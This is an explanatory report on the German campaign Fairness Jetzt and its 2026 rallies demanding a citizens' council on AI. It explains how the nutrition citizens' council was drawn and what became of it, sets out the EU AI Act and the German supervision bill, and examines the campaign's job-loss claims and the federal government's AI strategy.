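# Fairness Jetzt and the demand for a German citizens' council on AI

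## What a citizens' council is and who makes AI rules for Germany

Fairness Jetzt ("Fairness Now") is a small German protest campaign that wants residents to have a say in how the state regulates artificial intelligence. In January 2026 it protested outside the Federal Chancellery in Berlin, the office of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and demanded citizens' councils to regulate AI. On its recruitment web page, *Mitmachen* (2026), the campaign calls itself the first movement for democratic AI regulation.

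A citizens' council (*Bürgerrat*) is a group of residents, drawn by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it with the help of moderators and give recommendations to the body that commissioned them. Writers in English usually say "citizens' assembly" or "mini-public". *Künstliche Intelligenz und Bürgerräte* (Sack, Blank and Freier, 2025) lists three defining properties, the first of which is sortition, the choice of people by lot instead of by election or appointment. *Federal citizens' assemblies*, an overview by a German information portal on the subject, counts 49 such bodies at federal level since 1982. One of them, which Jain (2025) describes, dealt with disinformation in 2024. The Bundestag, the elected federal parliament, first set one up itself in 2023, on nutrition.

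A citizens' council has perhaps 160 members, who write proposals themselves and normally have no power to put them into effect. In a referendum, by contrast, every eligible voter may answer yes or no to a finished proposal, and nobody has to listen to the other side first. In *Humanistische Union kritisiert die Auflösung der Stabsstelle für Bürgerräte im Bundestag*, a press release from a civil rights association, Dingeldey argues that councils could prepare referendums, which German law hardly provides for at federal level.

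Members of an expert commission are chosen for their expertise, while in a citizens' council experts only advise the members. Eleven scientists nominated by the parliamentary groups advised the nutrition council. In a statement published by the Bundestag, they stressed that they had taken no part in the members' decisions or in wording the recommendations. Some of the members' working groups read the scientists' comments on their drafts and overrode them.

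Finally, a council differs from an opinion poll because its members work on a question for several weekends before giving their views, whereas poll respondents may never have considered it. It is hard to measure how much difference this work makes. When evaluators questioned members of the nutrition council a year after it ended, 18 of the 62 who replied said they had at least partly changed their opinion, and another 24 gave a half-and-half answer. These are self-reports from well under half of the members, probably the more committed ones.

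### How a council works

The nutrition council, whose full title began *Ernährung im Wandel* ("Nutrition in Transition"), is the best German example for seeing how the procedure works, because the Bundestag published the council's own account and paid for an outside evaluation.

A citizens' council starts when an authority decides to hold one and words the question. On 10 May 2023, for example, the Bundestag asked for a precise picture of the measures people wanted for a healthier and more sustainable diet, and of what they were ready to contribute themselves. It added six guiding questions on matters such as labelling, food taxes and waste. The breadth of this remit caused trouble later.

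According to the Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten* (2024), the council's final report, the organisers drew just over 80 municipalities of different sizes and from different federal states. They then sent invitation letters to 19,327 people chosen at random from those municipalities' population registers. Anyone aged 16 or over living in Germany could be invited, including people who cannot vote in federal elections. Of those invited, 2,220 volunteered, about 11%.

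Volunteers are not a cross-section of the population, and a plain lottery among them would reproduce their lopsidedness. Organisers therefore use a stratified draw, a lottery with quotas. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 20,000 people receive an invitation. Group A makes up 20% of them and accepts at a rate of 2%; group B makes up 80% and accepts at 6%. That yields

- from A: 4,000 × 0.02 = 80 volunteers
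- from B: 16,000 × 0.06 = 960 volunteers

A plain lottery among the volunteers for 160 seats would give group A about 12 of them. Proportional quotas give A 32 seats and B 128. A volunteer from A then has a 40% chance of a seat (32 in 80), while a volunteer from B has a 13% chance (128 in 960). The quotas are still fair to B when chances are counted from the invitation, because they offset the difference in willingness to reply. People invited from either group have the same average chance of a seat, 0.8% (32 in 4,000 for A and 128 in 16,000 for B).

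The real figures from 2023, shown in the table by level of education, were more extreme than the example. The last column shows what a plain lottery among the same volunteers would have produced on average.

| Highest level of education | Volunteers | Seats | A volunteer's chance | Seats in a plain lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary | 70 | 33 | 47% | 5 |
| Upper secondary | 562 | 85 | 15% | 41 |
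| Tertiary | 1,588 | 42 | 3% | 114 |

Besides education, the council had to match the population in age, sex, federal state and size of municipality. Separate lotteries for each trait could not meet all these quotas at once, so a computer program assembled 1,000 possible councils of 160 people that each did. Volunteers with a rare combination of traits appeared in more of these councils than others. On 21 July 2023 Bärbel Bas, then president of the Bundestag, publicly drew number 187 from the thousand.

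Quotas determine how many seats a group gets but not which of its members volunteer, and no program can change that. If the letters of 2023 reached the educational groups in proportion to their size, fewer than 2 in 100 people with lower secondary education accepted, compared with roughly 31 in 100 with tertiary education. The 33 members with lower secondary education matched the quota on schooling, but they were unusual in their group for wanting to spend their weekends discussing food policy. People who accept may be more interested in the subject, trust politics more or have more free time than their neighbours, and population registers record none of this.

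The Bundestag tried to correct for one such difference by requiring the council to reflect the share of vegetarians and vegans in the population. As a result, 140 members ate meat, 16 were vegetarian and 4 were vegan. Organisers of a council on AI could set a similar quota for people's use of AI tools. A quota for their hopes and fears about the technology would be harder to set, because it would need a reliable figure for the whole population.

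Sack, Freier and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal wrote the official evaluation, *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 1* (2024). They found that the stratified draw had clearly reduced the usual surplus of highly educated people, but they also saw gaps. They advised future organisers to add migration background to the quotas and to seek out reluctant invitees in person, partly to bring in a wider range of political opinion.

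Once the members have met, they hear from experts. In the nutrition council, several speakers with differing views addressed each topic, and members could also propose speakers. Members mostly talked in groups of seven or eight, with a neutral moderator to make sure everyone spoke. The organisers repeatedly reshuffled the groups by lot to prevent cliques. Fact-checkers were available to answer questions, and the results of each round went back to the full assembly. On the second weekend, 17 members of the Bundestag joined the discussions and answered questions about existing law and what was feasible.

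Besides hearing lectures, members visited a dairy farm, a ministry canteen and the distribution centre of a food bank, and they had to put together a supermarket dinner for a family of four on nine euros. The food bank visit influenced the result by bringing the idea of passing on unsold food to many members' attention.

After that, the council mostly narrowed down its options. More than 70 suggested topics were reduced to seven fields, and each member had three adhesive dots to distribute among them. Labelling, animal welfare and affordability won. Education did poorly because members had just learned that the federal states (*Länder*) are responsible for schools and that advising the Bundestag on them would have no effect. Several members protested afterwards that this was the subject many of them cared about most, and the council later brought it back as a general recommendation outside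 the ranking. Next, 69 proposed measures were grouped into fifteen bundles. Members kept nine of these and developed them into twelve draft recommendations. One group split evenly over a tax on sugar in soft drinks and could not find a compromise, so the council wrote one draft for the tax and one against it, neither of which reached the final list.

A recommendation passed if more than half of those voting said yes. Members then rated each one from 1 (unimportant) to 6, and the nine with the highest average became the core of the report. Only 113 people voted. Eighteen had dropped out over the months, and illness and a train drivers' strike kept others at home on the last weekend. Sack and colleagues judged the discussions respectful and productive, but many members complained about time pressure and a voting procedure they found hard to follow.

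The last two steps are the council's report and the official answer, which the council does not write. In the case of nutrition, the difficulties began at this stage.

### What became of the nutrition council

The council met on three weekends in Berlin and in six online evening sessions between 29 September 2023 and 14 January 2024. In *Die erste Runde im Bürgerrat Ernährung im Wandel*, Dänner (2024), who handled public relations for the organising team, reported a strong public response and intense debate while the council was still under way.

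The members handed over their report on 20 February 2024. The table lists the nine recommendations in the council's order of priority, with the share of members who voted for each and the attention each received from a Bundestag committee.

| Recommendation | Yes votes | Committee session on it |
|---|---|---|
| Free lunch for all children | 87.6% | Public hearing, 13 May 2024 |
| Compulsory state label on food | 88.5% | Public hearing, 4 November 2024 |
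| Duty on food shops to pass on edible food | 84.1% | Public hearing, 23 September 2024 |
| Clear information on animals' origin and living conditions | 81.4% | None |
| New tax rates for food | 72.6% | Finance committee, 18 December 2024 |
| Healthy meals in hospitals and care homes | 84.1% | Health committee, 13 November 2024 |
| Consumer levy to pay for animal welfare | 70.8% | None |
| Age limit for energy drinks | 79.7% | Public hearing, 10 September 2024 |
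| More food inspectors, more openness about results | 77.9% | None |

The free lunch was also the most expensive item. According to Slow Food's *Was bleibt?* (2024), experts put its cost at about five billion euros a year, and the council wanted it introduced within eight years, starting with nurseries and moving up through the school classes.

The full chamber debated the report on 14 March 2024, with mixed reactions, according to *Bundestag discussed Citizens' Assembly recommendations*. It then passed the report to the committee on food and agriculture, which held the four public hearings. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and an early election followed in February 2025. The committee closed its work with the Bundestag's *Sachstandsbericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2025), in which committee chairman Hermann Färber said there had been no majority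 for doing more than taking note of the report. The Social Democrats (SPD), who had supported the council and led the government, wrote in the same document that none of the recommendations had become policy.

The SPD blamed this partly on the early election but more on the lack of a majority inside the coalition. The parties' positions support that explanation. The Free Democrats (FDP) voted for the council in 2023 and sat in the coalition until it broke up, but by January 2025 they saw no need for councils in federal politics and called it inefficient to spend millions of euros on one for results that parliament already knew. Even the SPD rejected part of the tax proposal, arguing that more expensive meat would hurt people on low incomes. A few more months would have allowed hearings on the three neglected items, but would probably not have produced the votes for a five-billion-euro lunch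 programme.

The evaluators reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. In *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 2*, Sack, Marx and colleagues (2025) compared parliamentary documents from before and after the council's vote and found no measurable change in policy, but they strongly qualified this finding because the parliamentary term had ended early. They did find that the council had shaped parliament's agenda on nutrition and markedly influenced the debate in the press. The members were disappointed with parliament but not with the council; 54 of 62 rejected the suggestion that they had wasted their time.

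On 9 September 2025 the newly elected Bundestag referred the report to its food and agriculture committee again. By October, however, Mehr Demokratie (2025), an association that had helped run the council, reported that the Bundestag had closed its staff unit for citizens' councils. Such councils still have supporters in the Bundestag. The Left Party tabled a motion for a new one on equal living conditions across the country, and Hausding (2026), in *Einberufung eines Bürgerrates zu gleichwertigen Lebensverhältnissen*, announced a debate on the motion for 8 October 2026.

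Powers over nutrition lie partly with the EU and partly with the *Länder*. The evaluators, Sack and colleagues, concluded that this had reduced both the council's room for manoeuvre and the chance that the Bundestag would act on the results. They recommended a narrower subject next time, one over which the federal level clearly has the power to decide, and AI as a whole does not meet that condition.

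### Who makes the rules on AI

Most of the law written specifically for AI in Germany comes from the European Union. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies in every member state without needing a national statute. The European Commission drafted it, and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it together. The Bundestag cannot amend it, and Germany may add its own restrictions on AI systems within the act's scope only where the text allows.

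The act sorts uses of AI by risk:

- **Prohibited practices** include social scoring, the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils.
- **High-risk systems** are those that help to decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a university place, as well as safety components in products such as machines and medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible.
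- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, whose users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and tools that generate deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, such as a spam filter, carries almost no obligations under the act.

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, rather than a German authority, enforces these rules.

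The obligations take effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most of the remaining rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for high-risk systems built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to August 2028 for products.

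Germany's remaining role is mainly supervision. Each member state has to lay down penalties and name the authorities that check AI systems on its market. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. The draft law from the Digital Ministry, which Karsten Wildberger leads, gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), best known as the regulator of telecommunications and energy networks. Campaigners noticed early that national law would matter here. In June 2024, Bündnis F5, an alliance of five digital rights and press freedom organisations, registered its aim of strengthening the protection of fundamental rights in the law that implements the act. The entry in the Bundestag's lobby register is titled *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (2024).

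Member states also decide some questions of substance. Each may decide whether its police can use live facial recognition in public places, within limits set by the act, and may pass rules on AI at work that protect employees better than the act does. Systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the act. *Fair and safe AI in Germany* (2026), a notice by the privacy group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst in support of Fairness Jetzt, gives automatic weapons as an example of a use to rule out, and that exemption covers them. A council could address recommendations on any of these points to the Bundestag. If it were asked how to regulate AI in general, many of its recommendations would concern law that only the EU can change, and the federal government could only argue for them in Brussels.

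## Fairness Jetzt: its protests in 2026 and its case for a citizens' council

Fairness Jetzt has made its case mainly at small rallies in Berlin. It started with a protest outside the Chancellery in January, but the exact date, turnout and speakers are undocumented. Most of the information on the later rallies comes from Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, which took part in them and supports the campaign. The group is a good source for the campaign's demands, which it reproduced in detail. As a supporter, however, it has little reason to dwell on a poor turnout, and its report on the June rally gives no attendance figure.

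### The rallies from February to November

*Chattie, wie zündet man ein Rechenzentrum an?* (Klute 2026), an article in the Berlin daily *taz*, describes a rally outside the Chancellery in February. Fewer than two dozen people came to demand stricter regulation of AI. Ana-Maria Ioanid, a 38-year-old programmer, stood on a van and gave the first speech of her life.

Fairness Jetzt may have organised this rally. The place and the cause fit, and the January action was only one of three events the campaign held before June, so this rally could be one of the other two. But many groups protest outside the Chancellery, and people can want stricter regulation without wanting a citizens' council. If the rally was part of the campaign, it is the only campaign event with a recorded turnout.

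On Sunday 7 June the campaign returned to the Chancellery for its fourth event of the year, by Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's count. Under the slogan "Your Work – Your Future – Your Decision!", participants called for stronger workers' rights and a say in how AI changes their jobs. Many were actors, voice actors and media technicians. The organisers drew the crowd into discussions and shared the results from the stage, which the group thought made the rally better than usual.

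As in the council that the campaign wants, people talked to each other before anyone announced a result. But the participants had selected themselves, largely from occupations where people already feel threatened, and a stratified draw is meant to prevent that kind of imbalance. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst concluded from the discussions that big technology companies should be expropriated, as the US senator Bernie Sanders had demanded, and that all of humanity should have a say in where AI may be used. The campaign's demand to the chancellor, as the group reproduces it, does not mention expropriation.

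The next documented rally took place on Saturday 31 October under the motto "For fair and safe AI". The keywords attached to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Fairness jetzt!* (2026) suggest that the protesters' concerns had widened. In June the group had tagged its report with terms such as jobs, democracy and the knowledge of humanity. In October it added billionaires, wars, errors, hallucination (an AI system's invention of false information), breakout and catastrophe. These keywords are thin evidence, since an ally of the campaign chose them. If they do reflect what the campaign now wants a council to discuss, the remit would range from job losses to catastrophe, a much broader subject than the one the nutrition council had already struggled with.

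On Monday 30 November the campaign moved to the Digital Ministry in Friedrichstraße. The demonstrators had asked the minister, Karsten Wildberger, to talk with them about how to regulate AI, but they received no positive response, according to Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Digitalminister aufwecken* ("Waking up the digital minister", 2026). Menhard's *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026) reported that at the government's Digital Summit that autumn, Wildberger had put people who point to AI's risks on a "Team No" and invited everyone to join his "Team Yes".

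The ministry was a more precise target than the Chancellery because its officials drafted the German law on supervising AI systems. The campaign had held at least six events by the end of November, four of them by early June and two in the autumn.

### Who is behind the campaign

Fairness Jetzt put its recruitment page online on 3 April 2026, more than two months after the January action. Visitors can subscribe to a newsletter, join a WhatsApp or Signal group, follow the campaign on social media and donate. The page does not list the organisers or give the campaign's legal form or income. The campaign also collects signatures on its website for a petition to the federal government, but neither the recruitment page nor the report on the June rally gives a total. This makes its support hard to estimate. The only known headcount, which may not belong to the campaign, suggests a very small group.

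Whether Fairness Jetzt is the first movement for democratic AI regulation, as it claims, depends on what "democratic" means. Among earlier campaigns on AI, Bündnis F5 was lobbying in 2024 on the German law implementing the AI Act, and voice actors ran a petition against AI in 2025. Those campaigns asked politicians for particular protections, whereas Fairness Jetzt asks for a procedure by which residents would write the rules.

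### The argument for a council

In the version that Aktion Freiheit statt Angst recorded in June, the campaign's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is changing everyone's working life and has a deep effect on society.
2. At present, a few US corporations decide how this happens.
3. The people affected should decide instead.
4. The government should therefore set up a citizens' council on AI, whose randomly selected members would draw up rules that bind politicians.

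The campaign adds that citizens' councils have proved themselves on difficult issues.

The claim about US corporations is partly right. American companies build many of the most widely used AI systems and choose, within European law, what to build and when to release it. But it is usually employers who decide who loses a job in Germany, when they buy an AI system and reorganise work around it. A council that dealt only with AI companies would miss many of the decisions that worry the campaign's supporters.

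German employees already have some influence over these decisions through works councils (*Betriebsräte*), which a company's staff elect. Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan to use AI, and the works council may call in an expert to assess it. If an employer with more than 20 eligible employees closes a site, the works council cannot stop the closure, but it can normally force the employer to agree to a compensation plan (known as a social plan).

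Fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council, and freelancers, including many voice actors, cannot vote for one. This gap in representation supports the campaign's case, though stronger works councils would be another way to fill part of it.

A lottery is not an obvious way to represent "the people affected", because a draw from the whole population gives few seats to the groups that are hit hardest. An occupation to which one resident in a thousand belongs would have an average of 0.16 members on a council of 160 people, and the chance of even one member would be about 15% (1 − 0.999<sup>160</sup>). Voice actors would probably have to appear before the council as invited speakers. If the aim were to let threatened occupations decide, negotiations between their unions and the companies would suit it better.

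The campaign's first premise, that AI changes almost everyone's life, implies that a cross-section of the population is the right group to ask. The case for choosing members by lottery therefore depends more on how many people AI affects than on how severely it affects them. A technology that destroyed one small occupation would be a weaker reason for a national council than one that slightly changed half of all jobs.

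Despite the slogan "Your Decision!", nearly everyone would have to accept decisions made by strangers, as they do with parliament. About 71 million people in Germany are 16 or older, so each would have roughly a 1 in 440,000 chance of getting one of the 160 seats. The lottery would give them a council that resembles the population more closely than the Bundestag does and whose members need not worry about re-election.

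The campaign's demand for a council is also in some tension with the other demands at its rallies. The participants in June wanted stronger workers' rights, but a council might instead conclude that Germany should adopt AI faster and spend the gains on retraining. If the campaign's supporters accept the procedure, they have to accept that they might lose, and a loss would matter more if the result were binding.

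The campaign calls for a "legally binding" council that develops "legally binding recommendations", but this wording leaves unclear how binding the council should be. A recommendation can normally be rejected. The campaign could mean that the Bundestag must pass the council's proposals into law, or only that it must vote on them. It is a separate question whether German law allows either. The campaign's appeal to councils as a proven tool does not settle the matter, because the nutrition council agreed on proposals that parliament did not turn into policy.

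### The programmer and the voice actors

In her February speech, Ana-Maria Ioanid warned that people could simply lose their jobs because AI replaces everything. Two weeks later, she received notice of dismissal. According to *Sie verlor ihren Job an die KI* (Neumann, 2026), her employer closed her site in March, and managers said that AI would do the work in future. This reason applied to the whole site, so the timing is not evidence that she was dismissed because of her speech.

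Ioanid's case is good evidence that at least one employer in Germany has given AI as the reason for closing a site, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. Managers may name AI when they are also cutting costs or moving work elsewhere, and only the company's later staffing would show whether software took over the programmers' tasks. The difference hardly matters to Ioanid, but it would matter to a council. Members might discuss retraining or a levy on automation if AI does the work, but rules on AI would not help if the company has moved the work to another country.

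The voice actors' complaint is about consent. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst reported that a voice actress at the June rally said she was being forced to sign an agreement allowing Netflix to train AI on her voice. She explained that her employer depended on Netflix. The report includes neither the text of the agreement nor a reply from Netflix, so it does not establish what Netflix may do with the recordings or whether it pays extra for them.

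If her description is accurate, the dubbing studio is under pressure because Netflix can take its orders elsewhere, and the studio can pass that pressure on to the voice actress because it can hire another speaker. Both are formally free to refuse, but she loses her income if she does. If she agrees, she may be helping to train a system that later competes with her for the same work.

Voice actors had organised against AI before Fairness Jetzt appeared. Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen's *Protect Art from AI* (2025), a petition from the German association of voice artists, ran from April to October 2025 and asked people to defend human creation against "artificial manufacturing". Politik & Kultur's *Sprechen erzeugt ein Glücksgefühl* makes a more specific proposal. It treats the voice as biometric data and calls for an unlimited right to object to its use. After an objection, a company would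 have to remove the recordings and retrain its system. It argues that paying the speaker afterwards would not be enough, because only the cost of retraining would deter violations.

Such a right would help people whose voices a company had used without asking. It would do less for the voice actress at the rally, who cannot afford to say no. She would need a protection she could not sign away, such as a ban on making dubbing work conditional on consent to AI training, or a minimum payment for that consent. The Bundestag has considerable freedom to legislate on performers' contracts and pay, so it would have the power to follow a council's advice on this question, which is not true of AI regulation in general.

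The June report also describes factory workers in poor countries who must wear cameras on their foreheads so that companies can train AI on their hand movements. They receive no extra pay and have no unemployment benefit if machines replace them. The report names no company or country, and a German council could do little for these workers directly. But like the voice actress, they supply the data for a system that may take over their work.

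### Are 60% of jobs affected?

The campaign argues that AI could soon affect up to 60% of all jobs. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst gives no source for this figure. It probably comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose economists estimated in January 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and almost 40% worldwide were exposed to AI.

To measure how "exposed" occupations are to AI, the IMF's economists used an index that compares what AI systems can do, such as recognising images or processing language, with the human abilities each occupation requires. They count an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, so about half of occupations are highly exposed by definition, however capable AI is. In rich countries, more than half of jobs are highly exposed because so many people there work in offices, where the exposed occupations are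 concentrated.

The economists then asked whether AI was more likely to assist people in these occupations or to replace them. They considered, for example, how serious a mistake would be and how much the work depends on personal contact. A judge's work is highly exposed, but society is unlikely to leave verdicts to a machine. On this basis they divided the 60% into two parts:

- 27% of jobs were in exposed occupations where AI was more likely to help the worker.
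- 33% were in exposed occupations where AI could more easily take over the work.

Even the 33% is not a forecast of job losses, because an employer may use AI to produce more with the same staff. The index also does not estimate when any of this will happen, so the phrase "in the near future" in the rally report has no basis in the IMF's method.

The campaign's figure is a fair summary of the IMF's estimate if it means that AI could affect 60% of jobs, although many listeners will hear it as a prediction of unemployment. The estimate also gives some support to the case for a lottery. About 46 million people work in Germany, roughly 65% of those aged 16 or over. If the IMF's figure for advanced economies holds for Germany, a 160-person council chosen by lottery would include about 62 people whose jobs are exposed to AI (160 × 0.65 × 0.60).

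German research points to much smaller numbers for jobs that will disappear. In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, about 27% of companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. Those companies expected to cut 8% of their jobs on average. If all companies were the same size, that would come to about 2% of jobs (0.27 × 0.08), before counting those that companies expect to add.

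In a projection from late 2025, the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, and its partners estimated that AI would create or eliminate about 1.6 million jobs over 15 years, equal to about 3.5% of today's jobs. Roughly half of the 1.6 million would be losses, so the total number of jobs would hardly change. Such projections depend on assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI and what it will be able to do, and both have been changing quickly.

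In August 2026 the federal government said it saw no systematic job cuts because of AI and no deliberate hiring freeze. It considered fears of mass unemployment unfounded and wanted to rely on further training, according to heise online's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026). The campaign's petition is addressed to the government, which has an interest in giving a reassuring answer, but its view is consistent with the forecasts from 2025.

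It is also consistent with what happened to Ioanid. In a labour market with 46 million jobs, many offices could close and a small occupation such as dubbing could shrink drastically without visibly changing the national figures. Those figures are a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment has begun, but they provide little information about who is harmed by the changes already under way, or whether those people had any say in them.

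## The government's course on AI and the objections to citizens' councils

The federal government agrees with Fairness Jetzt that AI is changing society profoundly, but concludes that Germany should adopt it faster. It explained this course at its Digital Summit, a two-day conference of ministers, technology companies and researchers that opened in Berlin on 2 November 2026.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the audience that "AI is social policy", according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a commentary by a digital rights group. Kerl's *Merz* (2026), an article on the website of Merz's party, the CDU, describes his central message as a demand that human values guide AI. People who share those values can still disagree about whether a studio may train AI on an actor's voice, and Fairness Jetzt wants residents to settle such questions. Merz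 put more weight on competition. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026) reports that he said Germany must become a front-runner and wants to be one.

### Why the government wants more AI

The economic argument for AI starts from Germany's slow growth, ageing population and shortage of skilled workers. A government task force on AI expects the technology to help with all three, according to *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a critical commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org (Leisegang, 2026). If the task force is right, AI will often do work for which employers cannot find anyone. This is the government's best answer to fears about jobs, though it does little for the voice actors at the campaign's rallies, since a shortage of electricians does not create work for people who lose jobs in dubbing studios.

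Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger, also of the CDU, said in his opening speech that AI could be Germany's comeback if the country fully committed. Menhard (2026), in *KI-Torschlusspanik*, contrasted this hope with the state of the car industry, where Volkswagen had announced a 44% fall in profit in March.

The task force also argued, in the final report it presented at the summit, that Germany risked falling further and further behind the United States and China, and that the next 12 to 18 months would be decisive. That deadline matters for the campaign because a citizens' council is slow. The nutrition council handed over its report a little over nine months after the Bundestag's decision, and the committees then worked on the report for about another year. A council on AI that started at once could report within 18 months, but parliament would have little of that time left to act on the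 results. However, the task force's deadline is a political judgement, and many questions about AI at work will still be open in 2028.

The task force set these goals for 2030:

| Area | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Large companies | At least 80% use AI |
| Small and medium-sized companies | At least 55% use AI |
| Population | More than 80% actively use AI, privately or at work |
| Federal authorities | More than 90% have at least one AI application in productive use |
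| Economic output | More than 10% is AI-based |
| AI start-ups | Three times as many |

Some of these goals are less demanding than they sound. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the Digital Ministry, said the federal administration would "charge" its processes with AI to 90%. Under the task force's wording, however, an authority counts toward the goal if it uses a single AI application for its core tasks or to relieve its central administrative department. The government may also have lowered its goal for start-ups. In May 2026, it had aimed for four times as many as in 2025, according to Hightech Agenda Deutschland's leaflet *Leporello Künstliche Intelligenz*.

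The government and Fairness Jetzt understand participation differently. According to Menhard, the task force wants to strengthen trust, participation and democracy in "AI and society", one of its fields of work, and its measurable goal there is that more than 80% of people use AI. Fairness Jetzt wants people to take part in making the rules, and someone can use a chatbot every day without having any influence on those rules. The task force doesn't give residents that influence either, because it consists of working groups from inside the government.

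To reach its goals, the government wants to expand computing capacity and buy AI itself. In its *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, the Digital Ministry (BMDS) plans to at least double Germany's data centre capacity by 2030. Menhard noted that nobody at the summit discussed criticism of AI's enormous resource consumption.

The ministry also wants the state to become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer whose orders make it safer for suppliers to invest. The term appears in the *Neujahrsbrief*, BMDS's New Year letter, and Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* extends the idea to German and European AI applications throughout public administration. The roadmap measures progress partly by the number of administrative services based on AI. A higher number would mean that authorities had bought more AI, but it wouldn't measure whether decisions had become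 faster and more accurate, which residents would also want to know.

The ministry is already developing a tool to speed up approval procedures, and federal authorities use AI to check whether applications are complete and to summarise long documents. The government has more control over these uses than over the AI market as a whole, because it decides what its own offices buy and how they use it. A council could advise the government on these decisions with fewer limits from EU law. For instance, it could recommend requiring an official to review every AI-assisted rejection of a benefit claim.

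Merz and Fairness Jetzt both worry about dependence on American companies. Merz wants Germany to be able to control the technologies it relies on, and he argued that only front-runners can be sovereign. But for now, the government accepts American models while Germany and its partners develop their own. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie objected that governments had pursued this double strategy for decades while the dependence kept growing.

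Even if the strategy works, it would address only part of the campaign's complaint. A successful German or Canadian AI company would reduce the power of its American competitors, but its managers would still decide what to build.

Asked about Elon Musk's prediction of a world without paid work, Wildberger told the news agency dpa that he did not want to live in such a world and that no law of nature required it, because people could shape the process. Fairness Jetzt starts from much the same premise but disagrees with him about which people should shape it.

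Wildberger is more reserved about taxing AI. *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026), a news report, says that he treats an AI levy as a long-term option and wants AI to come into use first. There is a good reason to wait, because taxing a technology that companies have barely adopted raises little money and may discourage them from adopting it. But the state depends heavily on taxes and social contributions from wages. If job losses came before the gains from AI, the government would need money for retraining just as this revenue fell. A council could usefully discuss what should trigger the levy, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages.

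### Looser rules in Brussels, a supervision law in Berlin

Wildberger explained his view of regulation to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, when it debated the German law implementing the AI Act. In his speech, *Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026), he described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was an American company. He said the legal framework was faster and implementation simpler in the US, though the product worked no better there.

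The story illustrates how regulation can hurt a company, which may lose an order to a competitor abroad while it waits for legal advice. But it is weak evidence against the AI Act, because Wildberger did not name the founder or the rules that had held up German buyers, and most of the act's obligations for high-risk systems did not yet apply in March 2026. Uncertainty about future rules may have deterred buyers, but so may data protection law or ordinary caution.

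The government's bill gives the Federal Network Agency the main role in supervision and makes it the central contact point. Authorities that already inspect products such as machines and medical devices also check the AI inside them, while the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in the financial services it supervises. The bill provides for an independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency for especially sensitive uses, such as in policing, migration and the courts.

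This division of labour spares companies a second inspector for the same machine. It may also make it harder for people who believe AI has treated them unfairly to know which office is responsible, and the central contact point is meant to help them. The bill mainly sets out who inspects and who can impose fines. It does not cover most of what Fairness Jetzt complains about, from dismissals to contracts for voice recordings.

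The German government has pressed the EU for looser rules. The Digital Ministry wrote in its New Year letter that it was pushing ahead with the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package for simplifying its digital laws, to reduce bureaucracy and leave more freedom to innovate. In April 2026, Merz promised to take industrial AI out of the EU rules when he opened the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, according to *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*. At the summit in November, Wildberger again called for deregulation, including of the AI Act.

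The case for an exemption is strongest for machines, because they already have to meet their own safety rules and manufacturers may otherwise have to prove the same thing twice. How much protection workers would lose depends on whether those rules cover risks specific to AI, such as a robot behaving differently after a software update.

Leisegang reported that the German government also wants to change European data protection law so that AI companies can train their models on personal data more easily. The change could affect the campaign's supporters directly, because a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. Leisegang argued that large Chinese and American companies would benefit most, which would work against the independence Merz had called for.

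### Who was heard at the summit

Several observers criticised the government for giving civil society (associations and campaign groups outside the state and business) only a marginal role in the summit. Menhard reported that the organisers had moved critics to side events or had not invited them.

Menhard collected further criticism for the Catholic news agency KNA. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which defends civil rights in court, said it should not be mainly chief executives on a state-funded stage who decide who benefits from AI. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, thought the summit could have opened a debate about what Germany does and does not want to use AI for. That question would suit a citizens' council, although neither is quoted as asking for one.

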